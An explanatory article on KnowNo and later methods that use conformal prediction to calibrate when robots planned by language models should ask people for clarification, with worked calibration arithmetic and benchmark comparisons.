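# Allen Z. Ren's KnowNo and uncertainty alignment for robots planned by language models

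## How KnowNo decides when a robot should ask for help

KnowNo is a method for deciding whether a robot should carry out an instruction or first ask the person what they meant. In its standard example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The instruction fits both, and the metal bowl could wreck the microwave or start a fire. If the robot always picks a bowl without asking, it will sometimes be wrong, but it would be of little use if it checked every instruction. The user sets a target success rate, and KnowNo uses a statistical procedure to turn that rate into a rule for when the robot must ask.

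KnowNo is designed for robots that take their plans from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to predict what comes next. An LLM planner receives an instruction and a written description of the scene, then returns the robot's next step, which other software turns into movement. LLM planners have a good deal of common sense about kitchen tasks, but they also produce wrong plans with full confidence. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, which introduced KnowNo, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier planners either never asked for clarification or relied on carefully tuned prompts to decide when to ask. Neither approach showed the user how often the robot would succeed.

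Allen Z. Ren, first author of the KnowNo paper, was then a doctoral student at Princeton under Anirudha Majumdar and had also spent time at Google DeepMind. He describes his work as designing algorithms that let robots operate safely and robustly when their environment varies. All fourteen authors came from Princeton or Google DeepMind, and the paper won the best student paper award at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) illustrates the method with the request "pick up a bowl", which is clear when there is one bowl on the table, but should prompt the robot to ask for help when there are five. The article also says a surgical robot should have a much lower error tolerance than one that tidies a living room. Ren said the researchers also "want to minimize the overall amount of help that the robot needs."

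### What "uncertainty alignment" means

Ren and colleagues call their goal uncertainty alignment and define it by two conditions. The first, calibrated confidence, requires the robot to succeed in new scenarios at least as often as the user specified, with whatever help it asks for. This target success rate is 1 − ε, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept, so a target of 85% means ε = 0.15. The second, minimal help, requires the robot to reach the target with as little help from the person as possible.

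"Alignment" usually refers to making an AI system's goals agree with what people want. Here it means only that the robot's confidence should match its success rate. A robot could meet this standard perfectly and still carry out a foolish or harmful request, as long as it had understood the request correctly.

Formally, KnowNo defines a scenario as an environment, an instruction and the goal the person has in mind. The instruction only partly reveals the goal, and the robot succeeds if it reaches that goal. Using KnowNo requires collecting a sample of scenarios, but not knowing how they are distributed in the world.

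KnowNo formally measures help by the average number of options the robot offers the person, not by how often it interrupts. Suppose one robot offers two options in every scene, while another acts alone in half the scenes and offers four options in the rest. Acting alone counts as one option, so the averages are 2 and 2.5, and the measure favours the robot that always asks. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave directly minimising interruptions to future work. Their experiments also report the help rate, the share of decisions in which the robot asks, which is the more useful measure for most purposes.

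### From an instruction to five letters

For each decision, the LLM receives a prompt with the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. It writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal bowl there. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E.

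KnowNo then gives the language model the list in a new prompt and asks for the letter of the correct option. It reads the token likelihood of each letter, which is the probability the model assigns to that letter as the next piece of text. It drops every option whose probability falls below a threshold, and the remaining options form the prediction set. If the set holds one option, the robot carries it out. If it holds several, the robot asks the person to choose, usually with an ordinary question such as "Which one, plastic or metal?" If the right action is not on the list, the person supplies it.

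KnowNo has the language model choose among lettered options because the probabilities of whole sentences are hard to compare. A language model computes a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments), each conditional on those before it, so longer sentences tend to score lower. For example, if every token had a probability of 0.9, a six-token step would score 0.53 and a twelve-token step would score 0.28, even if both were equally sensible. Probability is also split among different wordings of the same act, such as "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and its paraphrases. Each letter is a single token, which removes the effect of length, and the instruction to write options that differ in meaning keeps out most paraphrases.

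Ren and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the same statistical procedure on sentence scores, in a simulation of an arm moving blocks and bowls. They scored sentences by the raw product of probabilities and by perplexity, which averages over sentence length. The target was 85% throughout.

| Kind of ambiguity | Variance of option length | Help rate, letters | Help rate, raw sentence score | Help rate, perplexity |
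| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute ("the receptacle") | 1.52 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Spatial ("next to the bowl") | 2.81 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Numeric ("a few blocks") | 8.51 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The numeric case is the worst because an option that names three bowls is much longer than one that names two. With either sentence score, the robot asked every time and offered about four of the five options on average, against 2.17 with letters. Ren and colleagues link the poor results to the variance in option length, which is plausible, though three settings are weak evidence for a correlation. Yet perplexity, which corrects for length, did no better than the raw product. They suggest that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidence more accurate, apart from solving the length problem.

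### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a cut-off so that the answers above it include the right one at a chosen rate. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. This suits LLMs, whose stated probabilities may be very inaccurate.

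The labelled examples form the calibration set. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios, drawn at random from the same distribution as the later tests, and marked the correct option in each; for single decisions the labelling took about an hour and a half. Each scenario then gets a score:

score = 1 − (the model's probability for the correct option)

A high score means that the model was badly wrong. For N scenarios, the threshold score q̂ is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / N quantile of the scores, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so q̂ is the 341st smallest score. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

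This works because the correct option's score in a new scene, though hidden from the robot, is equally likely to take any rank among the 400 calibration scores (ties aside). That follows from the method's assumption of exchangeability, which means that shuffling all 401 scenarios would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. The new score therefore has a 341/401, or 85.04%, chance of taking one of the first 341 places, and whenever it does, the correct option clears the cut-off and enters the prediction set. The rate at which this happens is the coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) also gives an upper limit on coverage of 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1), so with 400 scenarios the average coverage exceeds the target by at most a quarter of a percentage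 point.

If the 341st score is 0.79, for example, the cut-off is 0.21. A figure in the paper by Ren and colleagues gives the options for the two bowls probabilities of 0.44 for the plastic bowl in the microwave, 0.41 for the metal bowl in the microwave, 0.08 for the plastic bowl in the recycling and 0.03 for the metal bowl in the landfill bin. At this cut-off, two options pass, so the robot asks for help. Another of their examples has an apple, a dirty sponge and the instruction "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" Composting the apple gets 0.56, throwing the sponge in the landfill bin gets 0.20, and the remaining options get less. Only the compost option passes, so the robot acts without asking.

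If the prediction set contains only the correct option, the robot takes it, and if the set contains other options too, the person picks the correct one. The robot therefore fails only if the correct option is missing from the set, and the coverage guarantee from calibration limits how often that happens. The task success rate is at least 1 − ε, assuming that people answer truthfully, new scenarios resemble the calibration ones, and the robot can physically do what it has chosen. The paper extends the argument to multi-step plans.

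Sometimes more than one option is acceptable, as when either the Coke or the Pepsi would satisfy "bring me a cola". Ren and colleagues then treat the acceptable option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the correct one, both in calibration and in the proof, and the guarantee still holds.

KnowNo guarantees a success rate averaged over scenarios, which is weaker than a promise that the robot will ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous. In one kitchen example, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", with a Sprite and a Coke on the counter and two drawers to choose from. KnowNo's prediction set held only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot did not ask. The guess matched what the person wanted, but Ren and colleagues attributed it to a bias in the model towards top drawers. Such a lucky guess counts as a success under the guarantee, which also permits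 unlucky ones as long as they stay within ε overall.

The guarantee also doesn't make the questions useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that coverage would hold even if the scores were random noise. The sets would then be random selections of options, large enough to include the right one at the required rate. KnowNo's claim to minimal help therefore needs the extra condition that the model's probabilities are the true ones, in which case the average set is as small as possible. Ren and colleagues say only that this assumption "may be a good approximation" for large models.

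### Calibrating once and reusing the result

The 85.04% is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, but a household that calibrates its robot once uses only one of them. The true coverage for that set is fixed and may be above or below the target. Across possible sets, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − v and v, where v is (N + 1)ε rounded down. In the worked example, v is 60 and the distribution centres on 85%. A little under half of all calibration sets would give coverage below the target, and about one in a hundred would give coverage below 81%.

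Ren and colleagues respond by replacing the user's ε with a smaller, stricter value ε̂, chosen so that coverage reaches the target for 99% of possible calibration sets. The remaining 1% is the δ = 0.01 in their guarantee. For 400 scenarios and an 85% target, the largest v that meets this requirement is 44, which makes ε̂ about 0.11. This moves the threshold from the 341st smallest score to the 357th and raises average coverage to about 89%.

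This also makes the robot ask more questions. If the 357th score were 0.86, again an invented figure, the cut-off would drop from 0.21 to 0.14. The prediction set would then include the dirty sponge, at 0.20, and the robot would now ask about the rotten apple. A larger calibration set would shrink this margin, because coverage varies less between larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes.

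### How it performed

The experiments were run in 2023, mostly with PaLM-2L, a Google model that newer ones have surpassed. They are useful now because they compare ways of deciding when to ask for help while keeping the model the same.

In the simulation, a robot arm faced three blocks and three bowls, and the instructions were vague about an object's name, a number or a position. Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials of each method in each setting, with a target of 85%. The most obvious baseline was Simple Set, which uses the same letter probabilities as KnowNo but without calibration. It adds options, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes 1 − ε. In the rotten apple example, the total rises from 0.56 to 0.76 to 0.88, so Simple Set would offer three options, whereas KnowNo, with a cut-off of 0.21, acts without asking for help. Other baselines asked the model whether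 it was certain, asked it to list the plausible options, or polled it twenty times with different examples in the prompt.

KnowNo stayed closest to the target success rate overall, and the other methods drifted further from it as the instructions grew vaguer. Compared with Simple Set, it cut human help by as much as 24% at some success levels. Polling did well at moderate targets, but it took twenty times the computation, and in some scenes the model never chose the right option in twenty tries, so no threshold could include it. Asking the model whether it was certain also worked at some success levels, but that method gives the user no way to set the success rate. Ren and colleagues tried to strengthen the prompted methods by fine-tuning GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, but it overfitted every time.

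In the kitchen tests, a wheeled robot with an arm stood in front of an office counter with drawers, a microwave and bins for recycling, compost and landfill. Some instructions were clear ("Bring me a Coke"), others had several good answers, and some were ambiguous in ways that could be unsafe, such as those involving the microwave. The target was again 85%. To make the comparison fair, Ren and colleagues first tuned Simple Set in simulation until it chose correct plans as often as KnowNo. This required a nominal setting of 76%, so the setting did not predict Simple Set's actual success rate.

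| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Average options in set | Help rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| No help | 62% | 51% | n/a | 0% |

KnowNo produced the same share of correct plans while asking for help 14 percentage points less often. It still asked in two out of three decisions, which is a lot for a household robot, although many of the test instructions were deliberately awkward. A further trial, with a two-armed robot, used only ambiguous instructions. KnowNo asked for help 92% of the time, and 84% of its plans were correct, against a target of 85%.

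The 76% success rate in the table is well below the 85% the user requested. The robot's plans were right about 87% of the time, which met the target, but its movements worked only about 86% of the time once it had settled on an action. Multiplying the two rates gives about 75%, close to what Ren and colleagues observed, and the same arithmetic roughly accounts for the other two rows. Calibration covers the choice of action, not the grasping and carrying. A user who wants 85% of tasks done would have to set a higher target for the plans, and even perfect plans would succeed only about 86% of the time with these movements.

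In tests without the physical robot, changing the language model left the share of correct plans almost unchanged but could affect how often KnowNo asked for help. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, favoured the letters D and E over A and B regardless of which options they labelled. KnowNo still reached 87% correct plans with it, but asked for help in 86% of decisions, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L. A version of PaLM-2L trained to follow instructions cut the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the help rate stayed at 67%.

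## Cutting needless questions by improving the model's confidence

Calibration keeps KnowNo's success rate near the target however poor the language model's probabilities are, but poor probabilities make the robot ask the user more questions. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of only 0.05 in a fifth of the calibration scenarios. To reach an 85% target, the cut-off must fall to 0.05 or lower, and in each new scene every wrong option above that level enters the prediction set. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5.

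For a robot to ask fewer questions at the same success rate, its model must assign a higher probability to the correct option in the scenes where it does worst, and lower probabilities to the wrong options. Later researchers have tried retraining the model, checking the options against the scene, and having the model reason before it scores the options.

### Reasoning from stored examples

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, gave the language model a library of solved cases to consult. To build it, they took 400 tasks for which people had marked every valid option. They had the model list candidate actions for each task, showed it which were valid, and had it write an explanation of why. In one example, the instruction was "Put that drink in the top drawer", with an orange soda and a Pepsi on the counter. The model's explanation was that "that drink" could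 mean either, so both options were valid.

When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three stored instructions closest to it in meaning, using Sentence-BERT, which turns sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared. The three cases go into the prompt with their explanations and answers, and the model lists options for the new scene and explains which ones fit. For example, when the instruction was to dry an iPad in the microwave, the software retrieved a case about drying a shirt there. The model wrote that the instruction was unsafe and chose "an option not listed here".

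The method then has two versions. In the conformal version, the model gives a probability for each letter based partly on its own explanation, and the robot applies a calibrated cut-off as in KnowNo. In direct prediction, the model lists all the options it predicts are valid, and the robot asks for help if there is more than one. Direct prediction has no cut-off and no guarantee.

The human answers seem to matter a lot. Liang and colleagues also tested a method that retrieves explanations the model wrote without seeing those answers. On their safety benchmark, described below, this method named exactly the valid options in 81.5% of cases, compared with 93.0% for introspective planning with direct prediction. They attribute the difference to the misleading explanations the model often wrote when it didn't have the answers.

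The library makes the method more expensive. Running the original kitchen benchmark on GPT-4 cost $9.80 with direct prediction, compared with $4.80 for KnowNo, and people also have to label the stored cases. But a smaller library may be enough, since performance stopped improving at around 200 cases, and 100 were adequate for the simpler of two kitchen benchmarks.

### Asking when the instruction is ambiguous

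Introspective planning also changes the robot's goal. KnowNo is designed to reach a target success rate, so its lucky guess on "Put the soda in the drawer" counts as a success. Liang and colleagues want the robot's uncertainty to match the ambiguity of the instruction. By that standard, the robot should have asked, because there were two sodas and two drawers, and four actions fitted the instruction.

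The success rate and the help rate can't show this difference. They also miss bad questions. If a person asks for a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, KnowNo's measure counts a success as long as the right soda is on the list. Liang and colleagues therefore added several measures:

- The exact set rate is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains all the valid options and nothing else.
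- The over-asking rate is the share of clear instructions on which the robot asks anyway.
- The overstepping rate is the share of the robot's unassisted decisions that are wrong. A robot that rarely acts alone can have a high rate from only a few mistakes.
- Two contamination rates give the share of prediction sets with an option that doesn't fit the instruction, or with one that could be unsafe.

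Their safety benchmark adds ovens, trays, electronics and clothes to KnowNo's kitchen. Safety can resolve an ambiguous instruction. If a person says "Place the tray in the oven" and one tray is metal and the other plastic, the robot should use the metal one. In other cases safety rules out some options but leaves several, as when a person asks the robot to bake cookies and it could safely use either a glass tray or a metal one. Some instructions are unsafe however the robot carries them out, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, and the correct answer is "an option not listed here". To do well on this benchmark, a robot must decline some requests, which KnowNo's definition of success did not require.

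The results below come from 200 test cases with GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since superseded. The conformal methods had a target of 85%. In the "prompt only" row, the model names the valid options after seeing a few fixed examples.

| Method | Success | Help rate | Over-asking | Overstepping | Exact sets | Sets with an unsafe option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% | 7.0% |
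| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% | 3.0% |
| Prompt only | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 3.5% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% | 0.5% |

KnowNo asked about half of the clear instructions, while the conformal version of introspective planning asked about one in sixteen. The gain was larger with GPT-3.5, where over-asking fell from 88.5% to 9.0% at almost the same success rate. This is consistent with weak probabilities causing the needless questions. However, the conformal version did not make the robot's own actions safer. The robot took an unsafe action without asking in 1.5% of cases, compared with 1.0% under KnowNo, a difference of one case in 200.

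The original kitchen benchmark shows why a low help rate is not always good. All the published over-asking rates fit a test set with 63 clear instructions and 137 ambiguous ones, so a robot that asked exactly when it should would have a help rate of 68.5%. With GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo asked 144 times. Based on that split, 30 of those questions were needless because the instructions were clear, and KnowNo failed to ask for help on 23 ambiguous instructions. The conformal version of introspective planning asked 121 times, with 2 needless questions and 18 missed ones. Both methods succeeded 83% of the time. Introspective planning asked far fewer needless questions and slightly more useful ones, but it still asked too rarely overall.

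### Why the version without a guarantee did better

Direct prediction beat the conformal version on every measure of accuracy in the table. Part of the gap in success arose because the conformal robot was set to aim for 85%, below the 96.5% that direct prediction reached. That target does not explain the gap in exact sets, where direct prediction scored 93.0% and the conformal version 58.0%.

Liang and colleagues point to the assumption that only one option can be correct. The model has to answer with a single letter, so valid options must share the probability. In the drawer example, four equally good options would get at most 0.25 each, whereas the only valid option in a clear scene might get 0.75. KnowNo applies the same cut-off to both scenes. A cut-off low enough to keep all four drawer options may also admit a wrong option with the remaining 0.25 in the clear scene, while a higher one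 may drop valid options from the ambiguous scene. Direct prediction avoids this problem because the model can name one option or four without splitting probability between them.

They tried to fix this by calibrating whole sets of options. For each possible combination of options, they asked the model whether it contained all the valid options and no invalid ones, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They then calibrated a cut-off that would keep the true combination at the target rate. The robot acted without help only if the combinations that passed the cut-off contained just one option in total.

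This is a more natural way to represent an ambiguous instruction, but it produced very conservative sets and worked less well than the single-letter version. One likely reason is that five options allow 31 non-empty combinations, and a single wrong combination that passes the cut-off is enough to add needless options to the question.

For now, a user has to choose between better questions and a success rate they can set in advance. I don't think the lack of a conformal guarantee is enough reason to reject direct prediction.

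Direct prediction succeeded in 193 of 200 test cases. If those cases were independent draws from the scenarios the robot will meet, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 93% to 99%. Conformal prediction relies on much the same assumption, but it lets the user choose the success rate, which matters most when a planner's natural rate is too low.

### Whether the library and the calibration set overlap

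The conformal guarantee also depends on keeping the stored cases separate from the calibration set. If a calibration scenario were also in the library, the software would retrieve it and put the correct answer in the prompt. The model would then give the correct option a probability close to 1, which it could not do in a new scene. Calibration would set the cut-off too high, and the robot would fall short of its target success rate.

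Liang and colleagues report 400 tasks in the library and 400 in the calibration set, but do not state that they are different tasks. They also describe the original data as a single "calibration or training dataset" of 400 examples. Their results show little sign of overlap. Across both kitchen benchmarks and both GPT models, introspective planning with conformal prediction succeeded in 83% to 87.5% of cases. KnowNo, which has no library and so cannot have this overlap, succeeded in 83% to 84.5%. Serious overlap should have pushed introspective planning's success rate well below KnowNo's. Anyone who builds such a system should still keep the two sets separate, because the proof requires it.

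### Ruling out impossible and unsafe actions

A cheaper repair leaves the model's reasoning alone and corrects its probabilities afterwards. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners*, start from the problem that a model may favour an action the robot cannot perform. If a person asks for "my coffee cup", for instance, the model may propose picking up a coffee cup even though the scene description lists no such object. LAP multiplies the probability of each option by a feasibility score:

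score = probability of the option × feasibility of the action

The simplest feasibility score is 1 if every object named in the option appears in the robot's list of objects, and 0 otherwise. Another is the probability the language model gives to "True" when asked whether the action is "possible and safe" in the scene. Mullen and Manocha also tried a score based on a vision model's confidence that the named objects were in the camera image.

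In the microwave example from Ren and colleagues, the plastic bowl had a probability of 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41, so the robot had to ask. If the safety question gave the two actions feasibility scores of 0.95 and 0.10, multiplying each probability by its score would give 0.42 and 0.04. Any cut-off between those products would leave only the plastic bowl, so the robot could act without asking and would not offer the person a dangerous choice.

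Mullen and Manocha tested LAP with GPT-4 on KnowNo's kitchen tasks, using a wheeled robot without an arm. The robot drove to the object it had selected, and a person put the object in the robot's basket. At a 70% success rate, LAP asked for help in 42% of cases and KnowNo in 63%. The "over 33%" reduction in their abstract is this drop of 21 percentage points expressed in relative terms. Multiplying the scores from the object check and the safety question gave the best results. In the simulated block-and-bowl tasks, the object check alone worked best, cutting the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9% at a 60% success rate.

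These success rates are well below the 85% that Ren and colleagues set as their target. LAP's advantage also looks smaller over the full range of settings. Mullen and Manocha score each method by the area under its curve of success against help, where higher is better. In the kitchen, LAP scored 0.72 and KnowNo scored 0.67.

They did not calibrate the cut-off with conformal prediction either. They tried values from almost zero to 0.7 for both methods and plotted the resulting success and help rates. This is a fair way to compare two scores, but a user can't learn from it which cut-off will give 70% success in a new kitchen. Conformal prediction accepts any score, so it could be combined with either one to restore the guarantee.

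In that combination, the object check could exclude the correct option. If the robot's camera misses an object, every option that names it scores 0, even the correct one, and falls below any cut-off above zero. If the correct option scored 0 in more than 15% of calibration scenarios, an 85% target would force the cut-off down to zero, and the robot would offer every option. KnowNo's kitchen tests assume a correct list of objects, so they would not reveal this problem. In a small trial, a vision-language model described 20 scenes and listed objects that weren't there in 4 of them. The vision-based score helped to screen these objects out.

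Mullen and Manocha (2025) presented a later version at the IROS robotics conference under the title *LBAP*. Its abstract describes the method as Bayesian inference that accounts for both "scene grounding and world knowledge", whereas the earlier abstract described it in terms of action feasibility. The new description suits the original formula, because Bayes' rule multiplies an initial probability by a measure of how well an option fits the evidence. The headline result is still a reduction of over 33% at 70% success, which suggests the revision changed the justification more than the main experiment.

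### Training the model to give smaller sets

Early attempts at retraining, which seems the most direct way to improve a model's probabilities, failed. Ren and colleagues could not stop GPT-3 from overfitting, and Mullen and Manocha had similar trouble with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Mullen and Manocha's simulation, fine-tuning raised the help rate by 14% on average, largely because the model did worse on kinds of ambiguity that they had kept out of its training data.

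Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, had more success by including the prediction set in the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model to give the correct action a higher probability. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for any strong rival that would make the robot ask:

loss = −log(p_correct) + λ × penalty

penalty = max(0, p_rival − c) if p_correct ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

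Here p_rival is the probability of the most likely wrong action, c is the cut-off, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the cut-off is 0.21, the correct action has a probability of 0.56, and its strongest rival has 0.30. Both enter the prediction set, so the penalty is 0.09 and training lowers the rival's probability. If the correct action has a probability of only 0.10, it is outside the set and the penalty is zero. Training then concentrates on raising that probability, since a smaller set would be no use without the correct action. Wang and colleagues replace the sudden switch at the cut-off with a smooth curve so that the training algorithm can use its gradient. They also recalculate the cut-off at regular intervals, because it changes as the model learns.

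An earlier loss, designed for image classifiers, penalised large sets whether or not they contained the correct answer. The model learned nothing from it here because the untrained model was confidently wrong. At such extreme probabilities, small changes to the model barely altered the loss, so the gradient was too small to train on. The ordinary −log term in CoFineLLM avoids this problem.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, in a simulated grid world where a robot carries out missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". At each step the robot chooses one of six actions, including turning, moving forward and picking something up. They used 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing, and set a target of 95%.

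| Model | Help rate per step | Missions completed without help | Success with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.7% | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| CoFineLLM | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |

The help rate fell by 90.3 percentage points, and ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 87.3 of them. The new penalty removed about a quarter of the questions that remained, which was still useful because it let the robot finish about half of its missions alone instead of two in five. Both trained models exceeded the 95% target by a wide margin, so some of the questions the robot still asked were probably unnecessary.

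The benefit of the penalty shrinks as the target rises. At an 85% target, CoFineLLM cut the help rate from 3.7% to 1.0%, but at 96% the rate fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%, and the share of missions completed without help barely changed. Users who most need reliability would therefore gain the least. The weight λ may also have room for improvement, since the smallest of the three values Wang and colleagues tried (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) worked best.

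It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a kitchen. A grid world can generate thousands of missions, whereas Mullen and Manocha found it exceptionally difficult to build a large and varied enough set of robot scenarios. The mission with the yellow ball also leaves little doubt about what the person wants, and the robot asks because the small model is uncertain about which way to turn. Training can remove that uncertainty, but it cannot reveal which drawer a person has in mind.

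*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) argues that earlier methods did not distinguish well enough between uncertainty that comes from the model's limited knowledge and uncertainty inherent in the task. Its method, CURE, estimates the two separately. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that introspective planning cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, and warn that using it in safety-critical systems could lead to unsafe behaviour.

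## Longer plans, robot teams and agents that phrase their own questions

A robot that clears a table has to make many decisions in a row, and a modest failure rate at each one adds up. If each step of a ten-step task independently succeeds 85% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 20% of the time (0.85^10). To complete 85% of such tasks, the robot would have to get each step right about 98.4% of the time.

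A stricter target for each step doesn't fully solve the problem, because each action changes what the robot sees next. A robot that has put an apple in the wrong bin faces a different scene from one that put it in the right bin. Steps therefore depend on each other, and later ones may not resemble the single decisions in a calibration set. This breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee depends on.

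### Calibrating on whole tasks

KnowNo treats a whole task as one calibration example. Ren and colleagues collect complete tasks, label the correct action at each step, and record the probability the model gives it. The least confident correct step sets the score for the whole task:

score = 1 − min(p₁, p₂, …, p_T)

Here p_t is the model's probability for the correct action at step t, and T is the number of steps. Whole tasks can be drawn independently even when their steps are not independent, so the usual calibration works. It gives a cut-off c, and a complete plan passes if its lowest step probability is at least c.

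The robot can't check complete plans, though, because it must choose its first action before it sees the later scenes. Ren and colleagues show that it can apply the same cut-off one step at a time. For any plan, with p_t now the probability of its action at step t:

the plan is in the sequence set ⇔ min(p₁, …, p_T) ≥ c

⇔ p_t ≥ c at every step ⇔ every action is in the prediction set for its step

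Suppose calibration for a 75% target gives a cut-off of 0.30. A new three-step task might then go as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Step | Two most likely options | Options that pass | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.71, 0.12 | 1 | Acts |
| 2 | 0.46, 0.38 | 2 | Asks |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.05 | 1 | Acts |

Two complete plans pass, and their lowest step probabilities are 0.46 and 0.38. Any plan that starts with the 0.12 option has a lowest step probability of 0.12 or less, so the whole plan fails, just as its first action fails at step 1.

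Longer tasks give the model more chances to be unsure of a correct action, so the cut-off tends to fall and the robot asks more at each step. The cut-off falls less if the hard steps are concentrated in a few tasks, because the robot can fail those tasks and keep a fairly high cut-off for the rest. Calibrating on sequences takes advantage of this. A simpler method divides the allowed failure rate among the steps, which gives 1.5% each for ten steps at an 85% target. This is safe but assumes the worst case, in which every mistake falls in a different task.

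The calibration tasks contain only correct histories, which is enough even though a real robot will sometimes make mistakes. As long as each prediction set contains the correct action, the robot either takes it or the person picks it, so the history remains like those used for calibration. This changes only when a set omits the correct action, and calibration limits how often that happens in any step of a task. The scenes after a mistake may look nothing like the calibration data, but the task already counts as a failure.

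### Sorting food by someone's preferences

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items. They simulated a person who liked healthy food such as eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and Skittles, but told the language model only some of these preferences. The target was 75%, and each method ran for 50 trials.

| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Average options in set | Steps with help | Trials with help |
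| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | n/a | 0% | 0% |

As in the kitchen tests, the researchers tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success. At its nominal 75% setting, Simple Set would have asked for help in 87% of steps.

KnowNo came very close to its target, but with only 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its planning success runs from roughly 64% to 88%. The help rates are clearer evidence of how much long tasks burden the user. If a robot asks for help in 58% of steps and the steps are independent, it will finish a three-step task without asking only about 7% of the time, close to the 8% observed. A robot with a moderate per-step help rate can therefore interrupt the user in nearly every task.

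### Teams of robots

The number of joint choices grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each of N robots can choose from S actions, the team has S^N joint choices. With 28 actions per robot, two robots have 784 joint choices, and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹.

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents S-ATLAS, a planner developed at Washington University in St Louis in which robots choose their actions in turn. Each robot's language model receives the mission, the earlier actions and the choices its teammates have made in the current round. It scores the 28 actions for that robot alone, so fifteen robots need 420 scores per round. Each robot gets its own prediction set, so the user can also see which robot needs help.

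The guarantee carries over to teams almost unchanged. Wang, He and Kantaros put every robot's decisions in one sequence, take the lowest probability of a correct decision as before, and apply one cut-off to all of them. The target then covers the whole team's plan, assuming that the robots carry it out without errors and that people answer correctly.

The tests of S-ATLAS covered 110 simulated household missions with up to fifteen robots. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, 94.6% of plans were correct and the robots asked for help in 4.4% of decisions. At a 95% target, 96.6% were correct and the help rate was 8.1%. Robots using weaker models asked more often. At the 90% target, they asked in 8.9% of decisions with Llama 3-8b, a small open model from Meta, and in 25% with the older Llama 2-7b. Ten robots over ten rounds make 100 decisions, so even a 4.4% rate means four or five questions per mission.

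For comparison, Wang, He and Kantaros extended KnowNo to treat the team as one robot that chooses a joint action. They limited this comparison to two robots and 20 missions because scoring every joint action takes so much computation.

| Model and target | Help rate, S-ATLAS | Help rate, centralised KnowNo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-7b, 80% | 16% | 62% |
| Llama 2-7b, 90% | 29% | 88% |
| Llama 3-8b, 80% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
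| Llama 3-8b, 90% | 8% | 30% |

S-ATLAS planned a mission in three or four minutes, compared with 23 or 24 for the centralised version. The help rates are not quite comparable, because each joint decision in the centralised version covers two robots. But even doubling S-ATLAS's rates to allow for this would leave them well below the centralised ones.

A centralised version that needs less computation asks the model to propose four joint actions, much as the original KnowNo asks for four actions for one robot. It fails for a different reason: with GPT-3.5, the four proposals included a valid one in 95% of planning steps for one robot, but only 48% for three robots and 20% for ten. Asking for up to ten proposals barely helped with three robots.

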